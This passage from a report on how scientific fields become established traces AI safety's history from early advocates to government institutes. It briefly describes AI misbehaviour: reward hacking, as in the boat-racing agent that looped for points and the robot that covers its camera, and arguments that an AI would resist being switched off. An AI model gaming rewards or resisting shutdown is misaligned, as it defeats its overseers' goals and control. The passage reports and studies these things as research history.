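| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published two working circuits in one issue |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | The US nanotechnology programme had begun, and several groups were active |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Scientists found how to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat | 2013 | A prototype burger appeared at a public event |

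Some of these dates are more certain than others. The 1955 date for fusion was chosen partly because it lies about halfway between a false report of success in 1951 and the declassification of the research in 1958.

### What tended to come first

The eight fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years to become self-sustaining, a median of 18, with genetic circuits the quickest. Clean meat took 63 years largely because Snodin and Kinniment counted from the 1950s, when Willem van Eelen began trying to develop it. The mean is 23.5 years, but it excludes the two fields that were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. When Snodin included them, using a standard statistical method for incomplete cases, the mean rose to 31 years. That figure depends heavily on clean meat, the only field in the sample that went more than 40 years without becoming self-sustaining.

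In the 20 years before establishment, fields tended to acquire risk-tolerant money, practical designs, prototypes, a network of researchers in regular contact and often a key paper. People also came to believe that the technology was possible and would matter, and some of them had the means to support it. Prototypes had the most consistent timing, first appearing between the origin year and the establishment year in all eight fields. Across all the factors, about 44 percent of first appearances fell in that period. If timing were pure chance, the probability that a given factor would first appear in that period in all eight fields would be 0.44⁸, or about 0.14 percent. The probability that at least one of the 29 factors would do so is about 4 percent.

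Risk-tolerant funding alone was not enough to make a field self-sustaining. All eight fields that became self-sustaining had this funding beforehand, but some had it for more than ten years first, and the two unestablished fields had also had it for a decade or more.

Most of the eight fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate or wide public awareness. Special interest from government did not seem necessary either, since a field could apparently rely on general science grants without a programme of its own. Government money may still be necessary, as it was the usual source of risk-tolerant funding. In Snodin and Kinniment's own histories, governments play a large part in several fields, and two of their establishment years are based partly on American government programmes.

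The number of factors present was a better guide to whether a field would become self-sustaining than most single factors were. Snodin tentatively suggests that a field with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors is unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year, while one with more than 20 may be quite likely to. This is some evidence that a single well-chosen grant or event isn't enough to establish a field.

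In 2020, by Snodin and Kinniment's judgement, neither molecular nanotechnology nor SENS had a prototype, and both faced opposition from mainstream scientists. All eight successful fields had prototypes and no such opposition in the year they became self-sustaining. The opposition may partly result from prominence, because across the whole dataset it tended to appear as other factors became present. Molecular nanotechnology arguably had a prototype already, because a Japanese group moved single silicon atoms by mechanical contact in 2003. The Canadian experiments of 2025 and 2026 have a stronger claim to be prototypes. If prototypes help to establish a field, molecular nanotechnology should now attract new funders more easily.

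### Whether a field needs a famous advocate

The finding on prestigious advocates is compatible with Frickel and Gross's first proposition, that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main ideas of their day. Frickel and Gross were writing about how movements begin, while Snodin and Kinniment were asking what fields had by the time they could support themselves, often decades later. An advocate can also improve a field's chances without being necessary. A sample of ten technology fields cannot show that movements emerge just as often without discontented eminent scholars, which is what it would take to contradict the proposition. Snodin suspects that factors such as prestigious advocates were rare partly because they are hard to obtain, and thinks they may still be important.

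A famous ally is probably most useful to people whose colleagues are hostile, and only two fields in the sample were in that position. Frickel and Gross define a movement by the resistance it meets, but none of the eight successful fields faced scientific opposition when it became self-sustaining.

Quantum computing had a famous supporter in the Nobel laureate Richard Feynman, who spoke about it at a conference in 1981. Kinniment thinks this probably helped, and Frickel and Gross would expect such support to help a field start. But it did not make the field self-sustaining, and quantum computing stayed small until Shor's algorithm gave governments a reason to care.

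### How far to trust the coding

Snodin and Kinniment were not specialists in these fields. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches, and often recorded a "no" when they found no evidence for a factor. So a well-documented field would tend to score higher than an obscure one with the same history.

A more serious problem is that one person coded both the factors and the outcome for each field. Snodin coded DNA nanotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, and Kinniment coded the other eight. *Overview*, their guide to the data, says that the coder usually filled in the factors first and often found them helpful in choosing the establishment year. A coder who leaned towards years when several factors first appeared would create part of the pattern the study was looking for. Snodin tested for this and found that the factor count fitted the chosen year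 suspiciously well compared with the years on either side, though real turning points, such as Shor's algorithm, could produce the same result. When Snodin shifted the establishment years at random, typically by a few years, the link between factor count and establishment changed only modestly. The link therefore does not depend on exact dates, but this test cannot show that the coders' judgements were unbiased.

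Some of the findings are also close to true by definition. A field that can attract money from many sources will nearly always have risk-tolerant funding and at least five researchers in regular contact, which was roughly the test for a network. The finding on prototypes is more informative because a field could in principle attract money and people without a prototype.

The dataset has only two failures to compare with the successes. Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled, and they probably knew of these two through futurist and effective altruist circles, which may favour very ambitious ideas. Such ideas are more likely to lack prototypes and to annoy mainstream scientists. The coders also did not track whether a field later lost its independence. They dated artificial intelligence to 1956 and stopped recording its factors in 1974,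 so the dataset does not cover the later periods when the field's funding shrank.

All ten fields set out to build a technology, not to make one safe, so the results are harder to apply to reactor safety, biosafety or AI safety. A battery researcher can show a funder a battery that works badly and promise a better one, but a reactor safety specialist who prevents an accident has nothing similar to show. In safety work, the closest equivalent to a prototype may be a tool that gives useful results early, such as the genetic toxicologists' mutation tests.

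The definition of success may also be too broad for a safety field. A reader of the report commented that a field could get plenty of money from companies hoping to influence its conclusions and still count as self-sustaining. Companies have less to gain from biased research on batteries, since customers will notice if the batteries do not work.

### When scattered groups join up

Snodin and Kinniment first hoped to date objectively when a field became established, perhaps by counting papers, but they could not find a rule they were happy with. Researchers who study publication records have instead mapped co-authorship, linking any two authors who have written a paper together. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, did this for nine fields, including quantum computing, string theory and research on prions. Each field began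 as scattered groups of co-authors, many of which later joined into one large cluster that grew to include nearly everyone. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that a distinct field emerges only at this stage, when researchers share enough questions and methods to work together.

The simplest mathematical model of this change is a random network, in which every pair of authors is equally likely to have a link. Let c be the average number of links per author and S the share of all authors who belong to the large cluster. An author has on average cS links to people in the cluster, and in a big random network the chance of having none is e^(−cS). Authors with none are outside the cluster, so:

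S = 1 − e^(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, so there is no large cluster. At c = 1.5 the cluster contains about 58 percent of authors, and at c = 2 about 80 percent. Since each link joins two people, 1,000 authors with 500 links have an average of one link each and no large cluster. Another 250 links would bring about 580 of them together, so a small increase in collaboration can connect much of a field quite suddenly.

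Real authors need more links than this. In the nine fields, the average number of links per author at the transition ranged from 1.65 for cosmological inflation to 4.01 for carbon nanotubes. The main reason is that people write papers in teams. A paper by five people gives each of them four links but connects them to nobody outside the group. Bettencourt and Kaiser found that the network at the transition resembled a chain of tight groups, each joined to the next by a few people. Field size varied even more, from 18 authors for H5N1 influenza to 6,285 for sustainability science.

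Collaboration also became denser as these fields grew. In quantum computing, each doubling in the number of authors multiplied the links between them by about 2.3, giving the average author about 16 percent more links. In cold fusion, the number of links grew only in proportion to the number of authors. That field began in 1989, when two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, a result most other laboratories could not reproduce. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, reported that such "pathological" fields seem never to form a widely connected network, despite hundreds of publications. This is suggestive, but cold fusion is one case, and its researchers may have stayed apart because the work was failing.

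### What later studies found

*Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (Lee, Goh and colleagues, 2010) reports the same pattern, with a stage in between, in theoretical physics subjects followed from their beginnings. Small isolated groups first joined into a loose, tree-like cluster, which then became more interconnected as distant members began to collaborate.

The largest test, Citron and Way's *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018), produced less consistent results. It used software to sort 189,000 physics articles into 50 topics by their wording. In 22 topics, the topic's authors went through all three stages, in 17 they stopped at the tree-like stage, and in 9 they formed little or no large cluster. (The published counts add up to 48.) Gaps in the data explain some of the failures, because ten experimental topics did form large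 clusters in a fuller database. The results also depend on treating links as permanent. When Citron and Way deleted links not renewed within a few years, many clusters formed much more slowly or not at all. They warn that a field without a dense cluster may still be well established.

*Scale-free identity* (2024) reports no large co-author cluster in economic sociology or social network analysis. In transportation research, by contrast, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) shows the largest cluster growing from 3.4 percent of authors in 1975 to 67.4 percent in 2025. Newcomers can also increase the distances between authors as a network grows. *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century* (2026), on a theory that engineers use to model cracks, found that authors were working in tighter groups while distances across the whole network were getting longer.

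Larger teams may explain part of the joining up. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, found that papers from a field's earliest stage had about two authors on average, while those from its late decline had 4.5. Larger teams create more links even if no separate groups have come together. Singh and colleagues also found that 66 of 72 fields followed the same curve of rise and decline, but some of that regularity came from their choice of fields with a single clear peak.

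Researchers can share ideas without writing papers together, and citations sometimes show this. *A review on the use of complex networks in science education research* (2026) found 204 authors split into 52 separate groups that drew on some of the same literature. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) links papers that later authors cite together, and reports that the divisions between groups of cited papers weaken as a research area emerges.

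Even a clear identity may be temporary. *From Division to Unity* (Bao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the language of 11 million social science papers to trace computational social science, which applies computing methods to social questions. The field's papers were scattered in the 1990s and formed a recognisable cluster by 2014, then began to blend back into neighbouring disciplines as more researchers there took up its methods. Frickel and Gross would count this as one way for a movement to succeed, because its programme had become ordinary science, although a measure based only on separate clusters would have shown a decline.

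## Eminent supporters and the standing of AI safety

AI safety began among some of the same people who took up cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. In the 1990s, enthusiasts for future technology discussed all three on internet mailing lists. One enthusiast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless its builders gave it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem.

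Scientists of much higher standing had already raised the worry. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people should be quite sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Neither publication started a research programme, nor did Hermann Muller's warning about chemical mutagens.

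The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Yudkowsky's essays grew into a discussion site, LessWrong, in 2009. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and concentrated on mathematics. These groups were small, and the two university groups were run by philosophers and other scholars from outside computer science.

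Computer scientists had looked at the question and mostly dismissed it. In 2009 a panel of the main American society of AI researchers met at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion but favoured more research on checking how complex systems would behave.

### A bestseller and a textbook author

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. It could therefore be dangerous without malice. The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

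Neither was an AI researcher, but Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was. He had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. In spring 2014 Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists published a newspaper article complaining that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks. Russell also explained the problem in engineering terms. A system that maximises an objective will often push anything left out of that objective to an extreme. For example, if a factory's AI maximises output and its objective doesn't include river pollution, it will pollute the river as much as it takes to produce one more unit.

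Other prominent researchers thought this was a distraction. Their objections were of different kinds:

- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argued in 2014 that people were mistaking progress on narrow tasks for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own.
- Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.
- Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, argued that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, so machines would not have it unless someone built it in.

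Russell replied to LeCun that a robot needs no such urge. It can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Ng's objection, which was about timing, has held up least well. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support a similar view with a poll of eminent AI researchers. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent expected superintelligence in more than 25 years and 25 percent expected it never. Etzioni added these together and reported that 92.5 percent considered it beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that people can reasonably prepare for something more than 25 years away.

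### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, brought AI researchers and people from the small institutes together in Puerto Rico. The participants wrote an open letter and a list of research questions. The letter's signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and said that AI systems must do what people want them to do. Russell, Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed. So did LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leaders of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) counts more than 8,000 signatures.

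LeCun could sign the letter because it did not mention extinction or commit anyone to a view about superintelligence. The letter was therefore weak evidence of what its signatories feared, but it made the research respectable. Musk paid for a round of grants within months, and OpenAI started as a non-profit that December. In 2016, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and several technology companies formed the Partnership on AI.

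Belfield credits activism by AI researchers with shaping the debate in 2015, though Belfield worked at the Cambridge centre and was writing about allies. The same history lists a group on fairness and accountability in machine learning that began in December 2014, a month before the meeting. Interest in AI's social effects was already rising, and some of the new organisations might have appeared anyway.

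### Problems for machine-learning researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) took a different route to respectability. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. They described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their running example:

1. **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
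2. **Avoiding reward hacking.** If the robot earns rewards for seeing no mess, it should not cover its camera.
3. **Scalable oversight.** The robot has to learn which stray objects are rubbish even though its owner has time to check only a few of its decisions.
4. **Safe exploration.** It may experiment with mopping techniques, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

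A researcher could work on any of these with existing software and publish the result at an ordinary conference. OpenAI soon provided a memorable example of reward hacking when it trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

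Progress on oversight turned out to be commercially useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a program to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the robot. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions.

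"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addressed things that machine-learning researchers already cared about, which Frickel and Gross would recognise as framing. People who doubted Bostrom's argument could still agree that a robot should not knock over a vase. The paper also did not depend on its authors' fame. Amodei and Christiano were far less eminent than Hawking in 2016, but their colleagues could use what they had written. The drawback was that a researcher could solve a version of these problems for today's products without learning whether the solution would work on a superintelligence. Something similar happened in genetic toxicology, where companies adopted the field's tests to screen for cancer risks but paid little attention to risks to future generations.

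### Asilomar, 2017

The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. Participants voted on a list of proposed principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 percent supported. Most concerned research practice and ethics, such as privacy and shared prosperity. Five dealt with the longer term and were more direct than anything in the 2015 letter. They included planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. Another of the 23 was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Several thousand people signed the principles, including Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Hawking and Musk.

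According to Belfield, more than a dozen other groups published their own principles, and California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar list in 2018. But nobody was responsible for enforcing the list. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 depended on the National Institutes of Health for funding, and the agency could make their plan a condition of its grants, whereas AI companies had no comparable funder.

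### The 2023 statement

By spring 2023 ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed, but no leading company paused. Paul Berg's committee had succeeded with a similar request in 1974, when its field was small and its members were promising to halt their own experiments.

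On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded in 2021. Hinton and Bengio signed this time too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Norvig, professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. LeCun did not sign, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted, and neither did Meta's other leaders.

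The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* did not call for any particular action. Its organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make widely known how many experts shared that concern. In Suchman's terms they sought cognitive legitimacy, because they wanted people to treat extinction as an ordinary subject for discussion. They had some success. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament, and government summits on AI safety began that November. But ChatGPT had already drawn politicians' attention to AI, so the statement probably affected what they said about it more than whether they discussed it.

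### What surveys of AI researchers show

Famous signatories may not represent their colleagues. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the earliest substantial evidence of those colleagues' views, a survey from 2012 and 2013. Respondents put the chance that machines with roughly human-level abilities would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. But many had been at conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, which attract people with strong views. Only 29 of the most-cited AI researchers replied, and they put the chance at about one in five.

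AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, has since asked similar questions of people who publish at the main AI conferences. In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey year | Responses | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Want AI safety research prioritised more | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
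|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | about 48% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% | 2047 |

Support for safety research among AI researchers rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The following year, researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but their support for safety research hardly changed. The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change. Researchers therefore seem to have become more willing to support the work without becoming more pessimistic, roughly as the 2015 letter and *Concrete Problems* had urged. The surveys cannot show that either document caused the change, because AI systems also improved greatly between 2016 and 2022.

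Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that on one version of the question in 2023, the median was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

Researchers at University College London think that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction is bad survey design, because it treats them as forecasters and leaves no room for other concerns (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In summer 2024 the team instead asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people intend. In a separate question, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its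 risks.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the older method by pointing out that four differently worded questions produced similar answers. The two sets of results are compatible anyway, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. No single worry dominated the London survey, where the most common answer, malicious use, came from under 11 percent of respondents. Both surveys had low response rates, so nobody knows what the majority who didn't respond think.

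Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Only about a fifth of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that machines with very different goals can seek the same resources. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the survey does not show that reading about it makes people worry.

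Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But the earlier surveys did not include that question, so the result doesn't show how far opinion has moved.

### Did the endorsements come first?

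The best evidence for the value of elite endorsement comes from 2014 and 2015. The small institutes had been making the same arguments for about a decade with little effect on computer science. Then Russell and Hawking voiced their concerns publicly, thousands of people signed a letter, and grants and a Berkeley research centre followed within two years. Deep learning was also improving quickly, and Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, which may partly explain the timing. Still, Russell was worried before there was an impressive system to cite, and researchers could hardly dismiss a textbook author in their own field as an outsider.

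By 2023 the order had largely reversed. AI safety already had research teams at the leading companies, and some of its most famous supporters took up the cause because AI systems had become so capable. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but said in May 2023 that he no longer believed this. Bengio also described changing his mind after ChatGPT. Both had signed the 2015 letter, but they began campaigning only after the technology surprised them.

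Employees of AI companies have given similar reasons. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Stephanie Chan, who signed it, wrote of being surprised "again and again" by the speed of progress. In September, Christiano, who had helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

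These supporters have persuaded one another more than they have persuaded the government. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Amodei and other industry leaders called for a slower pace in 2026, but the Trump administration refused, and the president told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins."

### The companies' interest in the warning

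From the start, some people suspected the company heads who signed the 2023 statement of promoting their products, since a technology powerful enough to threaten the world may also seem worth buying. The Los Angeles Times asked in the full headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture regulation, and Ng argued that big companies were using the fear of extinction to burden competitors who give their models away. LeCun's employer, Meta, was one of those competitors. Critics concerned with present-day harms add that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic used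 a "veneer of safety" to market itself while giving too little attention to the everyday failures of chatbots.

The usual reply is that the fear is sincere and predates the companies' wealth. Bostrom, Russell and Bengio did not run AI companies, and Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. His testimony is useful because he was criticising both companies when he gave it.

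The reply addresses the accusation of lying, but a sincere warning can still be good for business. Signing the 2023 statement did not oblige the companies to do anything, so it is weaker evidence of their motives than what they give up for safety. The following month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law.

### Eminent names against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety applied this test to the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally in February, presenting self-improving AI to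 investors as an advantage, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as "a rare coalition".

The signatories were an odd group. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three mathematicians with Fields Medals, and Tegmark. Nate Soares, president of the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on AI ethics. The signatories could agree that Anthropic did not deserve its reputation without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A Fields Medal is also little evidence that someone knows much about AI companies, though other signatories, such as Geoffrey Irving and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had spent years on AI safety research. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were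 not among the names the organisers displayed.

In 2023 the same non-profit had used Amodei's signature to show that the danger was real. At least four people whose names it displayed in 2026, including its director, Dan Hendrycks, had signed both statements. By 2026, a reputation for safety was valuable enough for a company to advertise and for its critics to try to take away. This is boundary work again, but the company's critics wanted to stop it from using the field's name, unlike the earlier critics of AI safety, who had wanted to keep the field's ideas out of science.

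Anthropic had defended itself when Coxon resigned in September. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* said the company had always been open about AI's risks and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The November statement did not noticeably deter investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and that Anthropic had raised over $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

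## Catalytic events in AI safety

Eminent scientists had warned about AI for years, but governments did not begin setting up organisations to test the most advanced systems until 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch was a display of capability and involved no accident. Programmers could already use this kind of language model, but OpenAI added a free chat window, which let politicians type in a question and judge the answer for themselves. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release.

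ChatGPT was an unusual catalyst for safety research because, unlike a reactor accident, which shows that a technology can fail, it worked better than most people had expected. It most alarmed people who already thought that very capable AI would be hard to control.

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the new models, at first as much to help Britain build them as to make them safe. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction less than a week later. In June Sunak announced an international summit and put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just published an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI".

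Governments might well have acted without ChatGPT, though probably later. The European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Google and Anthropic had similar chatbots that they had not released, so the public would probably have had access to one within about a year. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, which makes it hard to separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from the general speed of progress.

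### Bletchley Park and the first institutes

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which still describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe. The US government announced its own institute the same week.

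The institutes' staff test what a model can do, for instance whether it can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen or break into a network. They also test how easily users can get round its safeguards. The institutes could hire specialists because the field had been training them for years. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined the British institute, and Paul Christiano became head of safety at the American one. The specialists also had a rough method for testing models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a group at Christiano's non-profit had tested whether the model could acquire money and copy itself to other computers. That group later became METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

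Governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The report, written by about 100 experts, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers can reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations. Its writers had the final say over the text, so they could work faster than the United Nations' climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The first full edition came out in January 2025. The writers added two short updates that autumn because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology, and published a second edition in February 2026. The United States supported the first edition but not the second. The second edition predates the incidents that most worried officials later that year.

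### Britain keeps its institute and drops "safety"

The summits soon moved away from their original subject, safety. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. But the French called their February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. India called its summit a year later the AI Impact Summit.

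Days after the Paris meeting, British ministers renamed their organisation the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's remit without weakening it. In October 2026 ministers announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

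On 29 November the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, about companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript, in which the institute's staff tell him they are highly uncertain but believe that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham, a Labour politician, credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute, and called it a global asset. The institute has kept its standing through a change of governing party, and so has gained some of what Suchman called cognitive legitimacy.

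A disruptive event helped here too. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that the warning followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham suspected that the attackers had used AI tools. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, so the attack probably added urgency to a plan he already had.

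The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's plans to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek G20 agreement on a "Manchester Compact" that includes prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. For now, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent, and Britain has no law requiring them to submit models for testing. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence.

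### The American centre loses its voice

The American institute started with much less money, since Congress allowed it at most $10 million in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Official interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding security flaws that the company at first offered it only to selected organisations. In May, as the Miami Herald reported, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American technical standards, notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for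 Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), puts the access period at up to 30 days and suggests the arrangement could become a basis for fuller oversight.

Like ChatGPT, Mythos drew attention because of what it could do. Officials responded mainly to its hacking ability, and planned to measure models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones the order would cover. This made the event less useful to specialists in other dangers.

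The order brought the centre little authority. By late June a senator was writing to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that a bigger budget might not be enough without a law setting out the centre's duties. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

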